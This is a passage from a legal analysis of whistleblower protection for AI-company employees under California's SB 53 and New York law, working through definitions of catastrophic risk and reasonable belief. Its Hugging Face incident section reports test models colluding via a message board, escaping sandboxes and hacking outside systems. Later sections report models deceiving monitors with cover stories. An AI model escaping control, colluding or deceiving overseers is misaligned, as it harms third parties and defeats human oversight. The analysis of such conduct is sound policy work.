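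For casualties, the definition depends on the probability that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, not on the expected number of casualties. The legislature did not specify how high that probability must be or over what period to measure it. The period matters because a chance of 1 in 10,000 each year is a chance of about 1 in 1,000 over a decade.

A high bar for severity is defensible in a law about catastrophes. But the law also needs a minimum probability, because nobody can rule out a one-in-a-billion chance that a capable model will contribute to a disaster. That minimum has to come from the word "material". Courts could require the same minimum probability for every danger, or they could accept a lower probability when the harm would be greater. The US Supreme Court took the second approach for securities law in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), where it held that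 the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The 5,000-death disaster in the table would not count if the minimum were 1 in 1,000 for every danger, but it might count if the minimum were lower for greater harms.

The evaluator and her manager could easily disagree about the probability as well as the test results. Suppose she thinks there is a 1-in-100 chance that someone will try to use the model for an attack in the year after its release, a 1-in-10 chance that such a person will get past the safeguards, and a 1-in-10 chance that the attack will then harm more than 50 people. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10,000. Her manager puts the same three chances at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, which gives 1 in a million. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, and too few such attacks have happened to tell from the historical record who is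 closer.

LawAI calls the standard "difficult-to-calculate" for this reason and worries that it will deter people from reporting. Tech Policy Press goes further, but overstates the burden, in writing that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. The evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe that it is. She doesn't have to prove that her estimate of 1 in 10,000 is correct, but she still doesn't know whether a risk of that size would be enough.

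"Foreseeable" should give her less trouble. The company tests for this very danger, so it can hardly argue that nobody could have anticipated it.

### What the model must contribute

The developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm, which requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without them. If an attacker already had the skill to make a weapon and used the model only to edit his notes, the model contributed little. The activities can be development, storage, use or deployment, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before the developer releases it.

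Tech Policy Press asks whether the definition covers human error or a vulnerability in a system's design. The definition excludes neither. If an engineer's careless configuration let a model escape and cause a disaster, the developer's use of the model would still have contributed to the disaster.

One of the act's exclusions covers information that the model outputs if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The manager might argue that everything in the volunteers' plans came from published papers. The evaluator can check this by searching the literature, which makes it one of the more factual parts of the definition. But a model that gathers scattered findings and corrects a user's mistakes may provide something that no paper does. The company cannot use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers,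 because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model. It could still argue that its own release adds little danger if attackers already have the rival's model.

The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Tech Policy Press objects that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed and injured people. A covered employee who feared a lawful military use of her company's model could not rely on the danger trigger. Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but this adds almost nothing because the definition already requires a material contribution.

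### What "specific and substantial danger" adds

The danger must also be "specific and substantial". The act does not define these words, though federal courts have interpreted nearly the same phrase in cases about government employees.

"Specific" plausibly means that the employee must be able to identify how the harm would happen. A general belief that advanced AI will end badly would not be enough. The evaluator can name the model, the test and the type of weapon, so she probably meets this condition.

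"Substantial" is harder to distinguish from "material". Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, so a company could argue that a substantial danger must be more probable than a material risk. The evaluator could reply that the act tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and that a small chance of thousands of deaths is a substantial danger in any ordinary sense. Both arguments are reasonable. If the company's argument succeeds, the evaluator has to meet two probability thresholds that the act doesn't state, instead of one.

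### Two definitions of a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in the Business and Professions Code determines which incidents companies must report to the state, usually within 15 days. The definition in the Labor Code determines which employees are covered, and it is broader in two respects.

| | Business and Professions Code | Labor Code |
|---|---|---|
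| Models | Frontier models only | All foundation models |
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights | Must result in death or bodily injury | Must result in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Must result in harm | Same |
| The developer loses control of a model | Must cause death or bodily injury | Same |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |

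Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model worth hundreds of millions of dollars and nobody is hurt. The company does not have to report the theft, so a security engineer cannot report its silence as a violation. She is probably a covered employee, so she could still use the danger trigger if she had good reason to think the thieves might cause a catastrophe with the model.

The Business and Professions Code defines property as "tangible or intangible", but the new whistleblower chapter of the Labor Code does not repeat or incorporate that definition. A company could therefore argue that stolen data or model weights are not property under that chapter. A court would probably give the word the same meaning throughout one act, but the legislature could have removed the doubt with a cross-reference.

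Deception is the hardest of the four incidents to identify. A developer can tell from its logs that a model disabled its monitoring, but deciding whether this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" requires another forecast.

The two terms also have different thresholds. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result, the developer must report the incident. An employee who foresees only that injury cannot use the danger trigger to warn of it. LawAI criticise the act for failing to protect employees who warn of critical safety incidents in advance.

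### The Hugging Face incident

A breach disclosed in July 2026 is a test case for these definitions. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a popular platform where developers share open-source AI tools, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

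OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards. The models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems to try to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report their finding that around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had worked together through a message board and that about 700 took part in the attack.

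California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Pho (2026) covered the hearing's aftermath for the San Francisco news site Mission Local in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The definition supports Snow's conclusion. OpenAI lost control of its models, but no deaths or bodily injuries have been reported. Property damage is not enough for a loss-of-control incident under either code, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes the reporting duty as covering loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". One could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised, since a model evaded control and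 carried out a cyberattack and some harm followed, but that argument works only if such a risk can materialise without causing a catastrophe.

Deception is the closest fit, because the models communicated through unauthorised channels and got round the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape, so the exception for evaluations probably did not apply. Reporting would then have depended on whether the models had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and whether their conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could answer yes to both, but Snow's office evidently did not.

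OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Jackson and Ford trace the earliest missed chance to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board. A covered employee on that team who went to the Attorney General in June could have pointed to listed conduct, because agents were already evading control. To meet the rest of the definition, she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could do harm on the scale the act requires. Perhaps she could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also break into a hospital network. But that is a prediction about a different target, and the attack that followed fell far short of the casualty threshold.

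On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to Smalley, Bonta argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also said that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

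The state's argument would only partly help a future whistleblower. According to Smalley, the suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Someone could also foresee that a model will escape without foreseeing that it will cause a catastrophe. Even 80 escapes would not amount to a catastrophic risk unless at least one of them, or the next one, could plausibly do enormous harm.

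OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. An employee could recognise such conduct without estimating casualties. But the request concerned what companies must monitor, and would not by itself have protected anyone who reported such conduct. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who suspected the proposal would also benefit OpenAI by burdening smaller competitors.

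For now, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that one of California's remaining tasks is to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The January 2026 dismissal

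Sayidali and colleagues describe the dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive who had a more ordinary concern, child safety. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sex discrimination, not for objecting to a product launch. She denies the discrimination.

Whichever account is true, the danger trigger probably would not have protected her objection. A product can harm children without helping anyone build a weapon, committing a crime unsupervised or escaping its developer's control. The harm would also probably occur one child at a time, so even a very large total might not come from a single incident. Her seniority and responsibility for safety would not change this, because a covered employee's report must still concern a catastrophic risk.

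She might have had a claim under section 1102.5 if she had told a manager that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children online, and had reasonable cause to believe it. A court would then have to decide why OpenAI dismissed her. If she had objected only that the product was unwise or unsafe, section 1102.5 and the danger trigger probably would not help her, even if she could prove that OpenAI dismissed her for saying so.

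## When an employee's belief is reasonable

If an evaluator thinks her company's model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, SB 53 protects her as long as she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, even if she is wrong. A court would therefore look mainly at her grounds for the belief.

People who call a reasonable-belief test subjective may mean that an employee only has to be sincere, in which case a company could never predict what its staff might report. Such a test would protect an employee who was convinced by a dream that the model was plotting against her. Or they may mean that the test requires a judgement on which informed people differ. For example, an evaluator and her manager may study the same results and disagree about whether a flawed plan for a weapon shows expert-level help. Courts that apply a reasonableness test do not accept sincerity alone,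 but they can protect an employee even if other experts think she is wrong.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

Reasonable cause normally requires an employee to actually hold the belief and to have an objective basis for it, meaning facts from which a reasonable person could reach the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated "reasonable cause" in section 1102.5 as an objective requirement in *Veto v. the Boeing Company* (2026). It upheld a ruling for Boeing that a lower court had made without a trial, so a claim under this standard can fail before a jury hears it.

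Good faith requires only sincerity. California already applies this standard when the state's own employees report a danger. Under the Judicial Council of California's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017), the state's model instructions for juries, the employee must have disclosed in good faith evidence of a condition that could pose a significant danger to the public or other staff. An engineer at a state agency who reported a dangerous AI model could rely on that rule without having to predict more than 50 casualties.

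SB 53 applies a good-faith standard to the anonymous internal channel and a reasonable-cause standard to protection from retaliation. Suppose a covered employee reads a colleague's alarming summary of a test and files an anonymous report without opening the results, which plainly contradict the summary and would have taken her a few minutes to read. She has used the channel properly, but on LawAI's reading she has no claim under section 1107.1(a) if her manager works out who wrote the report and demotes her. Lawrence Lessig thinks a good-faith standard would make the protection simpler, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

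There is a case for two standards, since a weak internal report may take up an hour of somebody's time, while a lawsuit is a much greater burden on the company. But people use internal channels for early, half-formed worries, which are the most likely to fail a test of reasonableness.

### Mistakes about the law

California's Court of Appeal decided in December 2025 that an employee can be wrong about the law and still have reasonable cause. Manuel Contreras thought his employer, Green Thumb Produce, was breaking the state's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. The act only forbids differences in pay based on gender, race or ethnicity, and his complaint involved none of these. A jury awarded him more than $182,000. The trial judge then set aside the verdict on his whistleblower claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, according to the National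 Law Review.

Contreras, who had a tenth-grade education, had relied on an FAQ about the law, and a deputy labor commissioner had told him there was a potential violation. In a passage quoted by the workplace-training firm Fair Measures, the court reasoned that a layperson could easily have misread the FAQ as he did, and that the jury was entitled to find his mistake reasonable.

Green Thumb had warned that such a rule would allow almost any complaint, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *Good Faith Mistake in the Law Still Supports Employee's Retaliation Claim*. But the court limited the rule. An employee must have "some legal foundation" for the suspicion and cannot rely on a law that does not exist, according to the law firm Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*.

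The decision could help the evaluator with the undefined words in SB 53. She puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 10,000 and considers this "material". If a court later decided that a material risk must be at least 1 in 1,000, she would have been wrong about the law, but she could argue that nobody could have known the figure when she made her report. This would extend *Contreras* from a suspected violation to a suspected danger. The argument still seems strong, because SB 53 uses the same phrase about belief.

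An objective test would also make the outcome less predictable for the employer. A court can reject an unfounded belief under this test, but when the facts are arguable, a jury may have to decide whether the belief was reasonable, and neither side can be sure how it will decide.

### Disagreement over policy

Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who merely thinks a lawful policy is bad. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2025) includes an optional instruction that employees get no protection for reporting policies they believe to be "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like". They must reasonably believe the policy is unlawful.

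That distinction comes from the California Court of Appeal's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012). Pamela Mize-Kurzman, a college dean, had told her superiors that it was illegal to let students register while they owed fees. At trial, the two sides' legal experts disagreed about whether the college had to turn such students away. The trial judge told the jury that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters" were not protected, and the dean lost.

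The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, partly because this instruction failed to distinguish between two kinds of report. The law did not protect the dean's criticism if she only thought the policy unwise, since its merits were a matter of opinion. It did protect her if she reasonably believed the policy was illegal, even if she also thought it unwise. The court quoted a federal ruling that an employee can reasonably believe there was a violation even when the violation is debatable.

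At an AI company, the difference between a policy opinion and a report of a violation may depend on how an employee frames her objection. A researcher who tells her manager that the company should wait another six months before releasing a model has given an opinion on policy. If she reports that the release would breach the company's published framework, and has good reason to think so, she has reported a violation of SB 53. She does not have to cite the statute. In a 2019 case that the Judicial Council quotes, a California court held that an employee's report need not expressly identify the law at issue.

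The Court of Appeal also held that the trial judge should not have required the dean to prove that she acted for the public good. A researcher who is angry about a missed promotion therefore has the same protection under section 1102.5 as a colleague who acts from conscience, if her belief is reasonable. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knows the facts. This matters in safety testing because a manager has often seen the results before anyone objects to them.

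In 2009 a California court warned that treating internal personnel complaints as whistleblowing would create "a legion of undeserving protected 'whistleblowers'". The rule against protecting mere policy disagreement is also meant to limit protection, but it was made for reports of lawbreaking. SB 53's protection for reports of danger covers lawful conduct, so a company cannot defeat such a claim just by showing that its decision was lawful.

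### The disinterested observer

Federal courts have had longer to work out when a belief about danger or mismanagement is reasonable, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers both. The leading test comes from the Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999). The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, reviews decisions of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' disputes.

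John White worked on education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 he criticised new quality standards for the colleges that taught there as too burdensome, and the Air Force moved him to another job. The board ruled that he had reasonably believed he was disclosing gross mismanagement, because he knew the programme and because others in similar positions shared his view.

The Federal Circuit reversed the decision and told the board to imagine a disinterested observer who knows the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out. The employee's belief is reasonable if that observer *could* reasonably reach the same conclusion. An employee's purely subjective view is "not sufficient even if shared by other employees", although the court accepted that the other employees' testimony might have some relevance.

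A belief that is subjective in the sense that it rests on sincerity alone does not meet this test. One that is subjective in the sense that reasonable people differ about it can still meet it, because the test requires only that the observer could reach the same conclusion, not that every observer would.

White lost when his case returned to the Federal Circuit five years later. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the court held that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not dispute that it was a mistake. White knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions took part in the programme, and no evidence showed whether the critics represented a consensus or a minority.

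The Federal Circuit judged White's belief by the information available to him when he spoke. This favours employees, because an employer cannot defeat a claim with evidence that the employee could not reasonably have obtained. If the AI company ran a better test a month after the evaluator's report and the model passed, her earlier belief could still have been reasonable.

The rule about debatable policies would be far worse for her, because her manager's reading of the results is defensible and that alone might defeat her claim.

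### What makes a danger specific and substantial

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit declined to apply that rule to warnings about dangers. Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parks and roads around Washington. In 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that her force was short of money and officers, and the government later dismissed her. The board had treated her warnings as a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ.

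The Federal Circuit held that the board had confused mismanagement with danger. A decision about police budgets is a policy matter but can also endanger the public, and the statute protects reports of danger separately. Congress has since made a similar distinction explicit. As *Turner v. Good* explains, federal law does not protect communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes they disclose a violation or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

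The judges gave three factors for deciding whether a danger is specific and substantial enough:

- how likely the harm is, since a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify;
- how soon the harm may occur, with harm in the near future counting for much more than harm in the distant future;
- how serious the consequences would be.

A 1978 Senate report gives two examples. An Environmental Protection Agency employee's complaint that the agency is not doing enough for the environment is too general to be protected. A nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate has identified a danger and is protected.

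In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that Chambers made a protected disclosure when she told a newspaper that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court reasoned that she had identified the harm and its cause, and that the harm had already begun. Her expertise in public safety supported the view that her belief was reasonable, and her supervisor had acknowledged that staffing could affect traffic safety. The court did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more in the next budget, because that remark disclosed no danger by itself.

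Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal courts have not required a catastrophe. Traffic accidents were serious enough in *Chambers*. In another case, the Merit Systems Protection Board held that possible bodily injury to hospital staff was serious enough, after an employee linked specific security failings to at least two incidents of patients threatening medical professionals. Those employees could point to accidents or near misses, but someone who warns of an AI-assisted biological attack is describing something that has not happened and has to rely on detailed evidence that it could.

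Likelihood is therefore the hardest factor to apply to SB 53. A 1-in-10,000 chance is improbable in any ordinary sense. Most catastrophes are improbable in any given year, so a California court that excluded every improbable harm would leave little of a law written for them. The Senate's example of a nuclear engineer suggests a better approach. An inadequate cooling system is a present defect, and the engineer does not have to show that a meltdown is likely.

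*Chambers* also bears on the argument that a "substantial" danger must be more probable than a "material" risk. The Federal Circuit connected "substantial" with the seriousness of the harm, and "specific" with its likelihood and timing. On that reading, possible mass casualties easily satisfy "substantial", but the company could still argue that "specific" requires a more probable danger.

### Which decisions a California court must follow

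None of these decisions interprets SB 53's danger trigger, and LawAI, writing in the month the law took effect, cited no ruling on it. Retaliation suits seldom reach an appeals court within a year, so the evaluator would probably be among the first to argue over the trigger's wording.

California trial courts must follow the state's Supreme Court and the published decisions of its Court of Appeal. Those decisions govern claims under section 1102.5, and they would probably carry great weight under SB 53 too, because the legislature used the same phrase, "reasonable cause to believe", in the same code. The model jury instructions are guidance, not precedent, and the Ninth Circuit's reading of California law does not bind state courts.

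The Federal Circuit's decisions apply only by analogy. In *Mize-Kurzman*, the Court of Appeal allowed judges to use federal whistleblower cases as a guide to California's statutes because the language and purpose were similar enough, but it rejected some of the limits that the trial judge had borrowed from federal law. The analogy is closer for reports of dangers, since SB 53 uses almost the same words as the federal act.

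But *Lachance* concerned a government agency. The Federal Circuit wrote that the act was not "a weapon in arguments over policy", and it started from a presumption that public officials do their duty properly. A private AI developer cannot claim that presumption. The court also expected the board to consider whether an employee was biased or self-interested, whereas California courts treat motive as irrelevant to whether section 1102.5 protects a report.

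### Three versions of the evaluator's report

Suppose the evaluator's results were clearer than in the original example. Two outside specialists have confirmed in writing that the volunteers' plans contain no serious mistakes, and the logs show that the safeguards failed repeatedly. She reports the model, the test, the type of weapon and the release date, which is two weeks away. Under the *Lachance* test, she has an objective basis for believing that the model gives expert-level help, and her training supports her judgement.

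This is close to the nuclear engineer's report. It also resembles a federal case, recounted by the Merit Systems Protection Board, in which an administrative judge found that a disclosure about measured arsenic levels in well water was protected. Unlike arsenic, which harms people who drink it, a model causes an attack only if somebody tries to use it for one. The company's main remaining argument would be that the chance of this is too small.

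In the original example, the evaluator can still have reasonable cause even though the plans contain mistakes and the manager disagrees with her. She needs to show that a disinterested observer could agree with her, not that the manager's reading is unreasonable. It would help if several qualified colleagues had looked at the results and agreed with her, provided they could explain why.

Her claim would be weaker if she had ignored facts she could easily have found, such as a follow-up test in the same folder showing that nobody could correct the mistakes even with the model's help. A court might also expect more of her than of Contreras, because expertise supports a well-founded belief but makes an elementary scientific error harder to excuse. In *Lachance*, the Federal Circuit cited an earlier case in which an employee's experience as an examiner made his claim untenable because he should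 have known better.

Her estimate of 1 in 10,000 also needs a basis. The company's tests may support her figure for how often people get past the safeguards. But if she guessed how likely an attack is and how likely it is to succeed, the company could call the whole estimate speculative. Her position would be stronger if she had written down her reasons before reporting, even if another expert would have chosen different numbers. A court would probably find her belief reasonable, but it is much less certain that it would also find the danger specific enough.

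In the last version, a colleague on the safety team has read widely about AI and become convinced that advanced systems will eventually escape human control and kill people. He tells the Attorney General that the company should stop developing them. He is sincere, he is a covered employee, and many distinguished researchers share his fear. But he cannot name a test, a capability of a particular model, or a way the harm would happen.

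His report resembles the complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency is not doing enough, and the danger trigger probably would not protect it. A court could rule that way without deciding whether his fear is reasonable, because even a well-argued belief about AI in general may not identify a specific danger. If he sincerely thought his concern met the act's description, he could raise it through the internal channel, but he would be relying more on his anonymity than on the law for protection.

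### A belief that many insiders share

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the models have become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

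Agreement among insiders does not make their belief reasonable under *Lachance*. White's colleagues agreed with him, and the Federal Circuit still required an independent review of the evidence. It is also unclear how widespread the doubts are. Mills does not say what share of either company's staff holds them, and people with strong concerns may be more willing to speak to a reporter. The 22 letters in White's case similarly did not show what share of his colleagues agreed with him.

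An employee who reports a danger does not have to prove that there is a consensus about it. Colleagues' shared belief is still useful evidence if they have seen the models' behaviour for themselves, but less so if they have mostly persuaded one another. Many of them also own equity and could profit from a successful release, which makes their doubts somewhat more credible.

The companies' own statements may help an employee more than her colleagues' opinions. In *Chambers*, the Federal Circuit gave weight to the supervisor's acknowledgement that staffing affected safety. Mills reports that Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after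 finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A company that has said or done such things would struggle to argue that no reasonable person could think a frontier model was too dangerous to release.

Some informed people reach the opposite conclusion. Axios reported that in the same month Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The insiders also disagree about whether the problem is fixable, but someone who expects a solution next year can still think a model is unsafe today.

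So a belief that one of these models is unsafe to release could well be reasonable. But as Mills describes it, the belief is too general for the danger trigger. "Unsafe to release" might refer to help with weapons, attacks on computer networks or loss of control, and each would require different evidence. It also leaves open whether a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

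Some of the observations behind the belief are more specific. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. A covered employee could describe one such model, the test in which it deceived its monitors, the systems it can reach and the attack it might carry out from there. Such a report would be much closer to the engineer's report on the cooling system. The danger trigger does not depend on release, so the company could not defend itself by saying that the model was unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

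Public warnings often mix general concerns with specific events. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said companies have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and that more senior employees are more concerned. He also pointed out that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. His remarks about methods and senior staff describe the industry in general. The break-ins are documented events, and an employee could base a report on them if she had evidence that her own company's model could do the same and cause far greater harm.

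Predictions about future models are the hardest to fit under the danger trigger. One researcher told Mills that if companies keep trying to make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The researcher may be right and may have excellent reasons for thinking so, but the Federal Circuit noted in *Chambers* that a danger that might only arise in the future does not qualify. A California court that followed *Chambers* could refuse to protect a warning about a model that nobody has trained yet.

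## What New York and Illinois enacted

New York and Illinois have both passed frontier AI laws modelled on California's SB 53, but in each state the broadest protection for an employee who reports a dangerous model comes from an older law that applies to every industry. New York's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois's law has provisions nearly identical to California's, but employees there can also use a general statute that requires much less of them.

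### How the RAISE Act lost its employee protections

The RAISE Act had a whistleblower section when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. That draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred large developers from punishing an employee for telling the company or the state Attorney General about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The employee needed reasonable cause for her belief, but she was protected even if her employer had broken no law, because the section applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk.

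Legislators had removed the section by the bill's final print, which PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates to 9 June. Both houses passed that version on 12 June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The passed text, which the New York State Senate published under the same title, has nothing on employees between the developers' duties and the penalties.

New York then had a second chance to adopt such protections. Hochul wanted the act to follow California's SB 53, which Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described as including whistleblower protections. She signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law on 27 March 2026. It replaced the act's entire text and copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but left out California's whistleblower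 provisions. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Published summaries disagree about this history. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the 2026 amendment removed the employee section, but that section had been dropped nine months earlier. A comparison table by METR lists the RAISE Act's obligations as the same as SB 53's, including whistleblower protections. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) was accurate when it appeared in May 2025, but it describes a draft that never became law. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) correctly names the RAISE Act as an exception among frontier AI frameworks, most of which protect whistleblowers.

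According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores, the act's other sponsor, explained the removal by saying his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. That belief was mostly correct.

### New York's general whistleblower law

Before 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law would have offered little protection to an employee worried about a lawful but dangerous model. Apart from reports of health care fraud, it protected an employee only if the employer had actually broken the law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger to the public, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*. An employee who was mistaken about either the violation or the danger was not protected.

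The legislature separated the two conditions and required reasonable belief instead of proof. Senator Jessica Ramos, who sponsored the change, told the Central New York Business Journal that it gave private-sector workers the protections public employees already had.

The New York State Senate's current text of *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* bars employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting a practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It does not set a minimum number of casualties, list things a model must do, or require that the harm come from a single incident.

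Several people whom California's law does not protect could therefore have a claim in New York. The billing engineer who finds alarming test results in a shared folder does not need to be responsible for managing risk. An employee who has good evidence that criminals will use a model to shut down hospitals can report it even though humans would direct the attack. Section 740 also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a dangerous practice. A safety executive who opposed a product launch because it endangered children could at least argue that the law protected her objection, although she would have to show that the danger was specific and substantial.

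Section 740 covers current and former employees, as well as individual independent contractors who are not employers themselves, so it protects a developer's freelance red-teamer. A red-teamer on the staff of an outside testing firm is in a weaker position, because the section concerns practices "of the employer", and her employer is the testing firm, not the developer. The original RAISE draft would have covered her, because it forbade a developer's contractors to punish their own staff for reporting dangers posed by the developer. Bores's argument does not account for the loss of this protection.

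Section 740 also lacks SB 53's express ban on contracts that prevent disclosure. If a company cancelled a former researcher's vested equity because she had gone to a regulator, she could probably sue, since the section forbids employers to "penalize" former employees who exercise their rights. But the section doesn't clearly stop the company from threatening cancellation in her exit agreement, and that threat might be enough to keep her quiet.

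### The duty to tell the employer first

A New York employee can report to almost any public body, including courts, police, regulators, and members of Congress and their staff. But before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. SB 53 has no such requirement. There are five exceptions, any one of which is enough:

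- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

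The last exception would often help people who test models. The evaluator's manager has seen her results and decided to release the model anyway, so she could reasonably conclude that telling him again would achieve nothing.

The exception for imminent danger is riskier to rely on. It applies where "there is" such a danger, while three of the other exceptions expressly depend on what the employee reasonably believes. If she went straight to the Attorney General because release was two weeks away, the company could argue that an attack was not imminent even if the release was, and that her honest mistake did not excuse her from telling a supervisor. She would be safer emailing her manager first.

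It can also matter which supervisor the employee tells. The section defines a supervisor as someone who directs the employee's work, or who has managerial authority to correct "the violation of the law" she complains of. The second part is hard to apply when no law has been broken. An employee with a danger to report should therefore tell her own boss, even if a manager in another department could do more about it.

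An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. A court can order the employer to reinstate her, compensate her for lost pay and pay her legal costs. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the retaliation was willful, malicious or wanton. The employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds. Unlike California's law, the section does not require the employer to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If the employee's claim had no basis in law or fact, the court can order her to pay the employer's legal costs. This gives companies some protection against baseless lawsuits, but not against baseless reports.

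From January 2027, employees in New York will also be able to use section 740 to report breaches of the RAISE Act, because section 740 protects reports of violations of any state statute. The version of the act that Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an employee could have reported a reckless release as a violation. The 2026 amendment removed that prohibition, and an employee who objects to a reckless but lawful release now has to rely on section 740's protection for reports of danger.

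### What Illinois added for AI developers

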